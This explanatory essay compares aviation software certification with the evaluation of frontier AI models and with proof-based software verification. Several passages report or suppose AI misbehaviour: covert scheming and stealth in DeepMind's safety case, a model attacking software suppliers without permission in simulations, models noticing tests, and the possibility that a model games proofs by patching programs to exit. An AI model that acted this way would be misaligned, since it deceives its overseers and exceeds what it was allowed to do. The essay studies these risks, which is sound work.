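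The main standard for aircraft software is DO-178C, which the American industry body RTCA published in December 2011. The US aviation regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), recognises the standard in *Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12( ) and RTCA DO-178( )* (2017) as an acceptable way, but not the only way, to show that software meets the regulations.

Engineers start by working out what would happen if each of the aircraft's functions failed. The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024) sorts these failures into five classes by severity. A piece of software is assigned a level based on the worst failure it could contribute to, and the developer has to meet every objective for that level. Typical objectives are that the requirements are accurate and consistent, and that the code complies with them. The counts in the table come from Rapita Systems,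 which sells tools for this work.

| Level | Worst effect of a failure | Objectives | Of these, checked independently | Code that the tests must cover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic: several deaths, usually with the loss of the aircraft | 71 | 33 | Each condition, shown to affect the outcome by itself |
| B | Hazardous: serious or fatal injuries to a few people | 69 | 21 | Each decision, both ways |
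| C | Major: distress and possibly injuries | 62 | 8 | Each statement |
| D | Minor: slightly more work for the crew | 26 | 5 | No requirement |
| E | None | 0 | 0 | No requirement |

Suppose some software controls the thrust reversers, which turn an engine's thrust forwards to slow the aircraft after landing. A reverser that deploys in flight can crash the aircraft, as happened to a Lauda Air Boeing 767 in 1991, so this software belongs at level A. A simplified requirement might be that the reversers deploy exactly when the wheels are carrying the aircraft's weight and the pilot has pulled the left or the right lever. The developer breaks this down into more detailed requirements, writes the code, and records which lines of code and which tests belong to each requirement. Reviewers can follow these links in both directions to find requirements that lack tests and code that shouldn't be there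 because no requirement explains it.

Engineers write the tests from the requirements and include values at and beyond the edges of the permitted range. Such a test would have found the fault in the midpoint program, which returns −1 when both inputs are 2,147,483,647.

Engineers then measure how much of the code those tests have exercised. At level C every statement has to run at least once. At level B every decision also has to come out both ways, and two tests would do this for the reversers. In one, the aircraft is on the ground and the pilot pulls the left lever. In the other, the aircraft is in the air and nobody touches a lever. Both tests would pass even if the programmer had typed "or" instead of "and", a slip that would let a pilot deploy the reversers in flight. Level A requires a set of tests like this:

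| Weight on wheels | Left lever | Right lever | Correct result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Pulled | – | Deploy |
| No | Pulled | – | Stay shut |
| Yes | – | – | Stay shut |
| Yes | – | Pulled | Deploy |

Each of the three conditions changes the result at least once while the other two stay the same, and the test with a lever pulled in the air catches the wrong "or". Testing every combination would take eight tests, or more than a million for a decision with 20 conditions. With this method, 21 tests can be enough for a decision of that size.

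For 33 of the objectives at level A, somebody other than the person who did the work has to check it, because a programmer who misread a requirement is likely to write a test with the same misreading. The FAA can ask to see any of the records. (A supplement, DO-333, allows proofs to replace some of the tests.)

### A level is not a failure rate

Rapita's table also lists a failure rate for each level, one in a billion for level A. Such tables are common but misleading, because DO-178C assigns no failure rates to software and rules out using software levels as failure rates in safety calculations.

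The one-in-a-billion figure is a target for the aircraft system. A catastrophic failure condition must be "extremely improbable", which the FAA defines as not expected during the total operational life of all aircraft of the type. Engineers conventionally put this at one in a billion per flight hour. They can estimate such figures for pumps and sensors from measured failure rates. A software fault, by contrast, is present from the first day and appears whenever an input triggers it. The FAA calls mistakes in requirements and design "errors" and does not count them as failures. It deals with them through development assurance, which is planned and systematic work that gives adequate confidence that errors have been found and corrected.

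The FAA first attached probabilities to system failures in 1982, and it still intends them to supplement engineering judgement. For emergency evacuation equipment, it requires particular design features or reliability demonstrations rather than probability calculations, because evacuations vary so much that it has found no way to define the scenarios. Designers must also assume that any single element will fail on any flight, however unlikely that is, and make sure the result is not catastrophic. If nobody can show that several failures are independent, as when two computers run the same faulty program, the FAA treats them as a single failure.

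No one can calculate a failure rate of one in a billion hours from 71 completed objectives. An assurance level reflects how much care people took, and engineers reasonably assume, without quantifying the effect, that more care leaves fewer dangerous faults. The level therefore doesn't provide the quantitative guarantee that Dalrymple and colleagues describe.

### Three standards from outside aviation

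IEC 61508 is a general standard for electronic safety systems, such as those that shut down a chemical plant in an emergency. It has four safety integrity levels, which have numerical targets, unlike the levels of DO-178C. At the highest level, a safety function in continuous use must fail dangerously less than once in 100 million hours. But the target applies to the complete function, including sensors and valves. For software, the standard lists techniques and recommends each one more or less strongly depending on the level, so its approach is close to aviation's. Its tables list the use of AI to correct faults as "not recommended" at every level except the lowest.

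A self-driving car can also crash when no part has broken and the software does what its designers intended. For example, its camera may be unable to tell a white lorry from a bright sky. The road-vehicle standard ISO 21448 covers such hazards and foreseeable misuse by drivers. Engineers classify driving scenarios as known or unknown and as hazardous or harmless. They use analysis, tests and road driving to find unknown hazardous scenarios and reduce the risk from known ones, until they can argue that the remaining risk is acceptable.

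UL 4600, first published in 2020, covers autonomous vehicles that drive without human supervision. It requires a safety case and lists many topics the case must address, but it does not prescribe particular tests or a pass mark. An independent assessor examines the case. The developer must also choose measurements to check whether the case's assumptions hold once vehicles are on the road. The evidence in a safety case could include a proof or the record of a million miles of driving.

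### Why engineers trust this way of working

A test runs the real system. When engineers run software on the computer that will fly, they also test the compiler, the chip and its 32-bit arithmetic, along with anything nobody thought to put in a model. Tests therefore cover the physical machine, which Fetzer complained no proof does, but only for the inputs that somebody tried. Similarly, engine manufacturers fire dead birds into running engines because it is very hard to calculate how blades, fragments and hot gas affect one another.

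Anyone can inspect a failure. A manager who could not follow a proof can look at a broken fan blade, and an engineer who doubts the result can repeat the test. Accidents also leave evidence, and aviation has institutions that investigate them and pass on the lessons.

Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. Flight-control software had repeatedly pushed the nose down because one faulty sensor indicated that the nose was too high. The software did what its requirements specified, but Boeing had assumed that pilots would recognise the problem and respond correctly within seconds. In 2020 Congress passed an aircraft certification law that called for an emphasis on clearly documenting failure modes and how long pilots take to respond to them. The FAA's 2024 guidance implements this instruction.

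The case supports both sides. People corrected a bad assumption for all later designs, which is what the system is meant to do. But no test written from those requirements would have exposed the assumption, and the correction came after two crashes.

The method also assigns responsibility. A named company applies for approval, and its file records who reviewed each requirement and how the company resolved each problem. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer report in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that the FAA, in its roadmap for AI, cautions against treating AI as a person and leaves accountability with the people who design and develop it.

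### Downer's explanation of why airliners are safe

John Downer, a sociologist at the University of Bristol, agrees that airliners are extraordinarily reliable but doubts that the tests explain it. His paper *When the Chick Hits the Fan* (2007) describes how specialists disagreed about how many birds to fire into an engine during testing, how heavy the birds should be and how fast to fire them. The tests use a real engine but only model the conditions in the air, so each choice rests on a judgement about which differences between the test and a real flock matter.

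*The Aviation Paradox* (Downer, 2017) argues that the calculations made before a new airliner enters service cannot in principle establish its reliability, because no feasible test programme could show that a catastrophic failure happens only once in a billion hours. Yet the calculations have turned out to be roughly right. Downer attributes this to engineers' decades of experience with very similar aircraft. Airliners fly an enormous number of hours, investigators study what goes wrong, and manufacturers change the basic design so cautiously that most of the lessons still apply to the next model. Nuclear reactors are few and varied, so Downer thinks similar calculations for them deserve much less trust.

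Downer gives an example of what only service can reveal in *737-Cabriolet* (2011). In 1988 part of the roof tore off an Aloha Airlines Boeing 737 in flight, and a flight attendant died. Boeing's engineers had expected the structure to keep any tear small, and their tests supported this. But the aircraft had made almost 90,000 flights, and tiny cracks at many rivets had joined up. Downer calls this an epistemic accident, one that happens because a well-founded belief is false. More diligence under the same belief would not have prevented it. After the accident, the industry changed how it inspects old aircraft.

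Certification engineers can reasonably answer that tests keep bad designs from reaching passengers, and that the cost of approval is one reason manufacturers change so little. The FAA's rules on older software combine both kinds of evidence. To reuse approved software, a manufacturer has to check its history for safety-related trouble and unresolved problem reports. The original approval can stand if the history and software level are acceptable and the software hasn't changed. If it has, the manufacturer has to work out what the change affects and verify those parts again. An older development process may stay in use only if it has no known deficiencies and has already produced certified software of at least the same level.

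These rules are hard to apply to AI because the leading products change every few months, and a developer may replace a model before investigators understand how it fails. A programmer who alters one function in ordinary software can often show that the rest is unaffected, whereas retraining a neural network may change all of its numbers. Heavy use of a popular AI service will quickly expose common failures, but it is weaker evidence about rare disasters or about what the next model will do with abilities that the last one lacked.

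If Downer is right, an AI developer that copies aviation's tests and records without its slow pace of change has copied the less important part. The developer could keep a model frozen for years, at least in dangerous uses, but competitors would be selling newer ones. This gives supporters of proof some encouragement, since a proof doesn't require a ten-year wait. But their world models would also be new and lack a service record.

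### Where machine learning breaks the method

Even a frozen neural network does not fit DO-178C. Bezzecchi and his co-authors, who work for Leonardo Helicopters, Airbus Helicopters and Collins Aerospace, explain that training on examples replaces the detailed requirements that would normally connect a high-level goal to the code. For example, a developer can require a network to find the runway in a camera image, and can test how often it does. But if one of the network's weights, the numbers set in training, is 0.37, reviewers cannot trace that value to a requirement that explains it.

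Code coverage also stops being informative for neural networks. It was informative for the reversers because different situations took the program through its conditions in different ways. The code for a typical neural network consists mostly of multiplications and additions, and every image passes through the same ones. The network distinguishes a runway from a motorway through its weights. A single test case can therefore reach 100% coverage, as Bezzecchi and colleagues point out, but this would be almost no evidence of how the network will handle the next image.

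After training a network on powerful computers, developers convert it to run on a small computer in the aircraft. The conversion can subtly change the network's outputs, so engineers have to check the converted network as well.

According to EASA, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency, engineers still need requirements for the system as a whole, but the layers of design produced by learning need different methods. Requirements such as a minimum detection rate are statistical, however, and a measured rate is reliable only to the extent that the test images resemble the images the camera will capture in flight.

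### The National Academies' research agenda

The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) treats the training data as the specification of a machine-learning component. Machine-learning researchers usually start with existing data, whereas a safety engineer would study how conditions vary where the system will operate and write down what the data must contain before collecting any. The study committee wants tools for writing such requirements and collecting data to meet them.

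It also proposes public datasets divided into scenarios, with an estimate of the harm that could result in each. Developers would have to keep the risk, meaning harm multiplied by probability, below a set limit across a range of assumptions about how common each scenario is. For example, a car might have to be safe enough whether one day in fifty is foggy or one day in ten. The world models of Dalrymple and colleagues use similar ranges of probabilities.

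The committee criticizes current approaches to both proof and testing. It judges methods for verifying neural networks to be orders of magnitude behind the best perception models, and says the usual proofs about small changes to pixels may matter less for safety than how a model performs when the weather changes. It also finds "major gaps" in the science and practice of testing, where researchers mostly measure a model's accuracy on one task and pay too little attention to the system around it. It proposes a new engineering discipline that draws on machine learning and systems engineering.

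The National Academies want manufacturers to "demonstrate and/or prove" that a system is sufficiently safe before broad use, instead of leaving safety to investigations after accidents. They also suggest review boards like those that approve experiments on people. Safety engineers and formal-methods researchers already agree on this point, since supporters of proof ask for much the same burden of evidence. However, the study is a research agenda, and its proposals are not binding.

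### Aviation's new rules are still drafts

Aviation regulators have come closer to usable rules. EASA's 2024 guidance introduces learning assurance, which extends development assurance to model training. Developers must show that they found and corrected errors in the learning process, and that the model performs well enough on data it has not seen. They document where the data came from, keep separate data for testing, and check that small disturbances do not greatly change the result. EASA also asks for a bound on how much worse the model could perform on new data than on the data used to measure it.

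EASA acknowledges that current technology may not be able to meet some of its objectives. Where developers cannot see far enough into the "black box", it expects them to address the residual risk by other means. For now, it will not accept machine learning in airborne software of level A or B. For unsupervised learning, in which the training data don't include correct answers, it accepts only level D.

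The FAA prefers to learn from individual projects. Bezzecchi and colleagues describe a small neural network from Collins Aerospace that advises pilots on the best cruising altitude. The network replaces a conventional algorithm that needed much more computing and presumably gave the engineers answers to check the network against. The engineers deliberately chose a level D function, where a mistake does little harm, and left the decision to the pilot. Collins documented the network, its training data and its test results, and the FAA agreed in writing on what evidence would satisfy the regulations. So machine learning can get through the existing process, at least for low-risk functions.

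A joint committee of the standards bodies SAE International and EUROCAE has been working since 2019 on a standard that both regulators could accept, called ARP6983 in America and ED-324 in Europe. According to slides from SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), the first issue goes no higher than level C and covers only models that are trained by supervised learning, in which every training example comes with the right answer, and that stop learning before they enter service.

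The FAA worries that this standard puts too much emphasis on the development process and too little on the finished model. It wants developers to set requirements for measurable characteristics of the model, such as its expected error and its sensitivity to small changes in the input, and then show that the deployed system meets them. This is a disagreement among certification engineers about their own method. The FAA's objection seems well founded. Reviewers can't read a neural network the way they can read conventional code, so a good process is weaker evidence about the resulting model.

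All of these rules are unfinished. The first ballot on the joint standard ended in April 2025 with about 1,800 comments, and the committee then aimed to publish in June 2026. EUROCAE's *WG-114* page still lists the standard as a draft, with a target date of 31 December 2026, and lists a supporting document planned for June 2027. In November 2025 EASA proposed its first AI regulations in response to the EU's AI Act. Comments closed in March 2026. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reports that by September EASA had not yet published its responses or a second proposal, for individual areas of aviation. EASA (2026) also opened a further draft of the technical guidance for comment until 12 August. This draft adds reinforcement learning, where a model learns from rewards, and systems that operate without a human present.

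The first issue of the joint standard does not cover large language models, because developers train them partly by reinforcement learning, which the committee has left for a second issue.

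## How frontier AI models are evaluated, and what certification engineers object to

The companies that build large language models decide every few months whether a new model is safe enough to release. For the most capable general-purpose models, called frontier models, they rely mainly on evaluations.

A certification engineer derives requirements from a system's purpose and tests whether the system meets them. An AI evaluator also runs tests, but often starts with a catastrophe and tests whether the model could help to cause it, so the reassuring result is that the model fails. If an aviation engineer sets up the test equipment badly, the software will probably fail and somebody will look into it. A model given poor tools or vague instructions will probably fail too, but that failure will make it look safer than it is.

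### One evaluation, step by step

Anthropic, the American company that develops the Claude models, evaluated Claude Mythos 5.1 for its September 2026 system card, the report a developer publishes with a new model. The section on chemical and biological weapons is a good example of how developers evaluate frontier models.

Anthropic begins with threat scenarios. In CB-1, the model significantly helps people with basic technical training, such as a science degree, to make or obtain, and then use, a known weapon that could do catastrophic damage. In CB-2, a well-funded team uses the model to develop a new weapon, which would otherwise require one of a few world-leading specialists.

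Nobody can try out either scenario, so evaluators use proxy tasks, which require some of the same skills but produce no weapon. In one CB-2 task, the model receives RNA sequences and a measured score for each, without being told what the score measures. It has to predict the scores of other sequences and design new high-scoring ones. Dyno Therapeutics, a biotechnology company, has given the same task to 57 people since 2018, so Anthropic can compare the model with skilled humans. The table shows the automated tests.

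| Scenario | Proxy task | Benchmark | Mythos 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CB-1 | Two long virology tasks | A score above 0.80 | 0.81 and 0.87 |
| CB-1 | Virology questions with images | 0.221, the average for human experts | 0.58 |
| CB-1 | Designing DNA fragments that get past suppliers' screening | All five criteria met for all ten pathogens | One pathogen of ten |
| CB-2 | RNA prediction and design | Better than three-quarters of the 57 people | Passed on both |
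| CB-2 | Predicting which altered virus shells will assemble | Better than a standard protein model | Passed |

A proxy can be a poor measure of what it is meant to represent. For example, Anthropic plans to drop the DNA screening test because its automatic grader may reject designs that would work and accept some that would not.

The next step is elicitation, drawing out everything the model can do. Released models refuse many questions about pathogens, and a refusal would look like inability. Anthropic therefore took several of the CB-1 scores from an earlier "helpful-only" version without the usual safeguards. Most of the experts who probed the model also used that version, with web search and research tools. On the RNA task, the final version had eight attempts, each with a graphics processor, two hours of tool use and a million tokens, while human participants had two to three hours.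 Anthropic then gave the model 24 hours, two million tokens and eight graded reports from an earlier model's attempts, and it did better on every measure. So, apart from lucky runs, a score on a test like this is a lower bound on ability.

Partly for that reason, evaluators set thresholds below the level they fear, so that they act before a model reaches it. This margin also allows for improvement between rounds of tests. Google DeepMind (2025) calls its tests early-warning evaluations and sets an alert threshold below each critical capability level. According to ConductAtlas, a site that archives AI companies' documents, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro reached the alert threshold for cyberattacks but not the critical level.

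The last step is to decide whether the model has crossed a threshold. Anthropic found it hard to say with full confidence whether Mythos 5.1 had crossed the CB-1 threshold, so it treated the model as if it had. It added filters that screen conversations as they happen, controls on who can get an exemption, rewards for reporting ways around the filters, and security against theft of the model.

Anthropic decided that the model had not crossed the CB-2 threshold, even though it had passed both automated tests. One of its eight attempts at the RNA task beat the best of the 57 people at prediction. Anthropic regards such tests as necessary but not sufficient, and gave more weight to experts who tried to plan attacks with the model. On a scale from 0 to 4, where 4 means insight comparable to a world-leading expert's, the biology experts gave its help a median of 2. Two chemistry experts compared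 it to a knowledgeable specialist, and a third gave it 0. The experts found numbers wrong by a factor of ten and doses that turned out to be guesses. The model rarely produced new ideas, and played down practical obstacles until someone challenged it.

In another, less reassuring exercise, five biologists, each working with an expert on language models, had 16 hours to plan how to protect crops against an imaginary engineered fungus. Two of the five teams had a specialist in plant disease. The graders could not reliably tell which teams these were, and the best team without a specialist beat one of the specialist teams on every measure. In this case, at least, the model made up for much of the missing expertise.

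The CB-2 decision therefore depends heavily on a few experts' judgments of the model's weaknesses. These experts mostly used the helpful-only version, and Anthropic suspects that its weaknesses are somewhat worse than the finished model's. Anthropic says this modestly lowers its confidence. A certification engineer would want evidence that the two versions behave alike before accepting results from one for the other. Anthropic did leave some safety margin by applying the same extra restrictions on sensitive biology that it had introduced for the previous model, Mythos 5.

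### The argument from inability

The conclusion about CB-2 relies on an argument from inability, in which a model is considered safe in some respect because it cannot do the harmful thing, regardless of who asks or how the model tends to behave.

In 2025, Google DeepMind published a more elaborate argument of this kind about the use of Gemini 2.5 Pro inside the company. It addressed scheming, in which a model covertly pursues goals its developers did not intend. The first premise was that a scheming model could cause severe harm only if it had both the stealth of the most skilled humans and a basic awareness of its own situation. The second was that tests showed the model lacked at least one of these. If both are true, the model cannot cause severe harm by scheming, so the argument does not require knowing what its goals are.

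That is a great advantage, because abilities are easier to test than goals. But the argument can fail as soon as a model improves, or when somebody finds a better way to use the old one. The second International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes several companies that released models with extra safeguards in 2025 because tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. In June 2026 Anthropic called its CB-2 decision on Mythos 5 "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". It thought that without safeguards the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers.

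It has also become harder to argue that frontier models can't carry out cyberattacks. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests these models, built a simulated company network that takes 32 steps to attack. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the attack, in three of its ten attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, while the next best model at the time completed 16. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* then recorded a sharp rise in success rates between two OpenAI models on tasks that involve real software and hardware. GPT-5.6 Sol had solved 14% of the easy tasks and 17% of the hard ones, while GPT-6 Astra solved 63% and 39%. Neither solved any in the top category, "Elite".

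OpenAI's highest threshold for cyberattacks, "Critical", covers models that can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help. Before it released GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI reported that it could not rule out that the model had reached this level, and it stepped up testing of its safeguards and security. Under such a policy, a developer has enough reason to add protection when it can't show that a model lacks a dangerous capability, even if it hasn't shown that the model is dangerous.

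Tests also become less informative as models improve. Anthropic was less confident in its August 2026 assessment of models that automate research than in earlier assessments, partly because its most concrete tests had become too easy to show whether a model was approaching the threshold.

Once a developer concedes that a model may be able to do harm, it needs other evidence that the model is safe. For misuse, it can argue that safeguards will stop people from getting the model's help to cause harm. Testers then have to attack the filters, and the test covers the model, the filters, the rules for exempting trusted users, and the staff who respond when someone gets past the filters. This combination is closer than the model alone to what certification engineers mean by a system.

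Safeguards against misuse by users don't determine what a model might do unprompted, so evaluators also measure its tendencies. AISI found that in simulations GPT-6 Astra attacked software suppliers without permission more often than earlier OpenAI models did. In July 2026, Apollo Research's *Scheming research* listed an assessment comparing GPT-5.6 Sol with other recent OpenAI models on strategic deception, scheming and sabotage.

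Tendencies are harder to measure than abilities. One success shows that a model can do something, but testers need many trials in realistic situations to learn how often it will. Some models can also tell when they are being tested. Anthropic accepts that Mythos 5.1 has enough access and autonomy for misaligned behaviour to matter, and the model is somewhat better at covert action than its predecessors. The case for releasing it therefore cannot rely only on evidence that it is unable to cause harm.

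### Who tests, and who checks the tests

Developers produce most of the evidence about their own models. Anthropic ran most of the Mythos 5.1 evaluations itself, and drew the conclusions even where Dyno graded the answers, as it did for RNA. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, lists twelve companies with published safety policies. It finds that the policies share several elements, including thresholds at which an ability would pose a severe risk and require new protection.

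Companies also bring in outside testers. OpenAI has supported independent tests of early versions of its models since GPT-4. For GPT-5 it arranged tests of long autonomous work, deception, cyberattacks and the planning of laboratory experiments, by outside testers using their own methods. Such tests can show that a company has underestimated a model, but not whether the company's reasons for releasing it are sound.

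METR has begun to review those reasons by examining the section of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report on models that automate research. METR's *Updated Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section* lists the private evidence it drew on, including five passages missing from the public report, a draft of Anthropic's internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions. The review updates an earlier version and anticipates changes that METR (2026) expected Anthropic to make in the public report.

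Some risks arise before release, because a developer's own staff use its best models first. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covers a month-long pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, in which METR assessed the risk of AI agents working inside these companies acting against their developers' intentions. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models and to the raw reasoning these models write before answering.

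In October and November 2026, developers agreed to embedded assessors, outsiders who carry out assessments inside a company. These assessors could learn things about training and internal use that nobody can learn from a finished report. But their presence depends on the company's agreement, so their position is weaker than a regulator's.

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them and reduce serious risks, and a voluntary code of practice describes one way to comply. Companies that sign the code agree to consider four kinds of risk in every case: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Their evaluations must be rigorous and draw out the model's abilities as well as people trying to misuse it realistically could. Qualified people must carry out the evaluations with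 enough time and computing power, usually alongside independent evaluators.

METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) shows what a developer's document on these matters might contain, with sections on evaluation teams, resources, rigour, outside assessors and monitoring after release. The duties for general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025. Under the Act as adopted in 2024, the European Commission can enforce them with fines from 2 August 2026, and developers of models already on the market in August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. The code specifies how to evaluate models but lets each company set its own criteria for acceptable risk.

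### What certification engineers object to

AI developers took the term "safety case" from engineers who have written such cases since the British nuclear industry adopted them in 1965. Some of those engineers think the developers have left out most of what made a safety case useful.

In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) object above all to when the safety argument is made. Developers and researchers usually make it once a model is finished, and argue only that tests found nothing bad enough to stop the release. Feakins et al. write that an aircraft is safe to fly because of decisions engineers made throughout its development, "not because when planes are tested they do not crash".

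Certification engineers want the safety case to begin before training and continue until the developer retires the model. It might record whether the developer changed the training data to limit knowledge of weapons, or how it weighed a new design that performs better but makes the model's reasoning harder to read. Without such a record, a safety case can turn into what engineers call paper safety, a document used to justify a decision people have already made.

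Feakins and colleagues also ask who decides which hazards count. One influential proposal limits its analysis to catastrophes, which it defines by billions of dollars in damage or thousands of deaths. But giving a system the wrong goal is a recognised hazard at any scale. If only catastrophes count, the same mistake would belong in one model's safety case and not in another's, depending on how much damage somebody expected it to do. At present the developer mostly makes that choice. (The four risks in the European code limit this freedom somewhat.)

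*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Campos Zabala and colleagues, 2026) applied the engineers' standards to DeepMind's safety case for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Six reviewers each spent about a day a week on it for three months. They praised DeepMind for publishing the safety case and for stating its reasoning and some of its weaknesses unusually clearly. But they could not tell whether the company had used it in any decision or had meant it only as research.

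DeepMind also left basic terms undefined. The reviewers themselves defined "severe harm" as a single incident that costs more than $1 billion, kills between 100 and 1,000 people, or causes thousands of casualties. It was also unclear whether "the model" included its tools, long-term memory and filters. "Internal deployment" could have meant use by a few research teams or by all of Google's roughly 185,000 employees, whose work includes Android, Chrome and Search.

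The reviewers also challenged the premise that severe harm requires exceptional stealth. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and cost an estimated $2 billion or more in Britain alone. In 2012 faulty software at Knight Capital, a trading firm, sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes and lost over $460 million. Neither incident required stealth. CrowdStrike's losses are well above the reviewers' definition of severe harm, though Knight's fall short of it. Both incidents were accidents, and DeepMind's argument was about a model acting on purpose. But a model would need only the same access and one careless approval to cause such a crash deliberately.

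Barrett and colleagues found moderate support for the claim that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked top human-level stealth on the tasks it was given, but only weak support for DeepMind's inference that it lacked such stealth in real use. It was also unclear how long the argument would remain valid. DeepMind assumes that if a model stays below an alert threshold, models it develops before the next regular tests will stay below the critical level. But developers are working to make models more aware of their situation because this makes them more useful, and the safety case relies partly on models lacking that awareness. The reviewers wanted the safety case to state what observations would invalidate it.

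Robin Bloomfield, one of the reviewers, has a more basic objection. In *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (2024), he and Rushby argue that testing alone is enough only for everyday risks. For more serious risks, engineers also need to understand how a system works inside, which Bloomfield and Rushby consider infeasible for AI at present. They don't expect proof to make up for this lack of understanding, and they call the proposals for guaranteed safe AI speculative.

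Instead, they would trust the AI as little as possible and surround it with simpler systems that engineers can assess in the ordinary way. These guards need well-defined safety requirements to detect when something has gone wrong. Defining them is feasible for a drone near a fence but much harder for a chatbot. For general-purpose AI, Bloomfield and Rushby rely more on recovering from failures, but concede that recovery is inadequate where the damage is irreversible.

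Companies that build products on frontier models have a related problem. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical robot manufacturer that wants an AI agent to write the software for machines that work beside people. The manufacturer knows how people will use its robots, and it could write a proper safety case for them if the AI developer supplied a safety case for the model as a component, but frontier developers don't currently offer these.

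The same paper cites Heidy Khlaaf, a safety engineer at the AI Now Institute, who is concerned that pressure to move faster reduces scrutiny. Using AI to write safety cases can make this worse. A good safety case used to be evidence that its writers understood the system, but a company can now generate a coherent one that nobody there understands.

### What evaluators can answer

Evaluators have a good reply to the demand for a defined use: they start from harms because they have no complete list of uses. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) explains that traditional safety cases depend on clear system boundaries, stable designs and known ways of failing. But developers of a general-purpose model find out what it can do only after training it. People use the same model to write poems and to attack networks, and its abilities change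 with the tools and instructions they give it.

Developers also cannot always check a model's output against a correct answer or compare the model with a certified predecessor. Lee and colleagues therefore accept arguments that a new system is no worse than what people use now, and they want developers to update safety cases continually as tests and monitoring reveal new abilities. This approach partly provides the life-cycle evidence that Feakins, Habli and Morgan ask for, but it concentrates on what happens after training.

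Some AI safety researchers doubt that the field needs safety cases. Ryan Greenblatt has argued that they encourage bad reasoning and that developers should focus on collecting evidence instead. Feakins and his co-authors reply that a proper safety case is a way of collecting evidence throughout development. The two sides are close here, since both dislike documents that argue for a predetermined conclusion.

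Evaluators can also object that reviewing a safety argument takes too long. Barrett's team took three months to complete one round of review on a single argument about one model. Anthropic published its system card for Mythos 5 in June 2026 and the one for its successor in September. If every model had to wait for several rounds of review, many would be out of date before they were approved. An evaluation that takes days can at least be finished in time to inform the decision.

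This is a fair description of the market but a weak defence of the method, because the developers set the pace themselves. The lack of a fixed use is also only a partial excuse, because a developer can define severe harm, state which tools and filters its argument covers, and log the hazards it considered during training without knowing everything people will do with the model. Much of that work would carry over to the next model, and reviewers would have less to reconstruct. Barrett and his colleagues spent part of their three months working out hazards and describing the system themselves, because they had no such material from DeepMind.

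## What a proof shows and what a passed test shows

In October 2026 Anthropic announced that its model Claude had proved theorems about 123 open-source software libraries. *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (Anthropic, 2026) describes the work, which the company did with Theorem, a start-up that builds verification tools. The two companies derived each theorem from an existing fuzz test, so supporters of proof and of testing were for once looking at the same programs. The two groups still disagreed about what anyone had learned.

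### How a fuzz test became a theorem

Google's OSS-Fuzz service continually fuzzes open-source libraries, shared code that other programs use for tasks such as unpacking compressed files and reading images. Each library comes with at least one fuzz harness, test code that passes the fuzzer's bytes to the library. *Pre-QED* (Lim, Tu and colleagues, 2026) explains step by step how Anthropic and Theorem used these harnesses in a pipeline called OSS-Verify.

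A compiler first turns the library and its harness into a single program for RISC-V, a family of processors with a published design. It also inserts checks that fuzzing engineers commonly use to catch errors that might otherwise go unnoticed. These checks crash the program as soon as it accesses memory it shouldn't, or does something the C language leaves undefined.

Software then generates the whole statement to prove from the program and two mathematical models, one of the RISC-V processor and one of how Linux treats a running program. The statement is roughly that for every input smaller than 64 MB, the program ends normally, whatever the operating system returns and wherever the data lie in memory. Claude writes a proof for Rocq, and Rocq's kernel accepts or rejects it.

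A proof that a program never crashes can cover more than memory errors. Some test harnesses compress an input, decompress the result and stop with an error if the output differs from the input. A proof that such a harness never fails also proves that compression loses nothing.

When Claude finds a real bug, it patches the library, and the software generates a new statement about the patched program for Claude to prove. Claude could make the proof easy by patching the program to exit immediately, because such a program never crashes. Anthropic and Theorem therefore penalised patches, gave extra credit for proving which inputs a patch affects, and audited a log of all patches.

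Claude's no-crash proofs covered 239 entry points, the places where a fuzzer feeds bytes into a harness. A typical proof has about 600,000 lines. The work took a few weeks, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026). By comparison, the proof of the seL4 kernel took roughly twenty person-years.

### What the proof adds

The number of possible inputs under 64 MB has more than 150 million digits, so a fuzzer can try almost none of them. How much this matters depends on how rare the bad inputs are. Suppose a fault appears only when four particular bytes have particular values. A tester who draws those bytes at random and runs the program 10,000 times a second will trigger the fault in about five days on average, or in about 58 million years if it depends on eight bytes.

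Good fuzzers track which parts of the code run and keep the inputs that reach new parts, so if the program compares the eight bytes one after another, a fuzzer can find them one at a time. If the program scrambles the bytes before comparing them, this tracking helps very little. How rare the bad input is doesn't matter for a proof, because even one bad input makes the theorem false. No proof then exists, and a prover who works through the program's branches gets stuck at the branch with the fault.

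OSS-Verify uncovered hundreds of bugs, including some that appear only with inputs of tens of megabytes, which fuzzing is unlikely to reach. Anthropic says some had escaped detection for years. One was a buffer overflow in libexpat, which reads XML files, according to the Russian news site OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026). These libraries had already been fuzzed, so the bugs are good evidence that attempting a proof finds faults that sampling misses.

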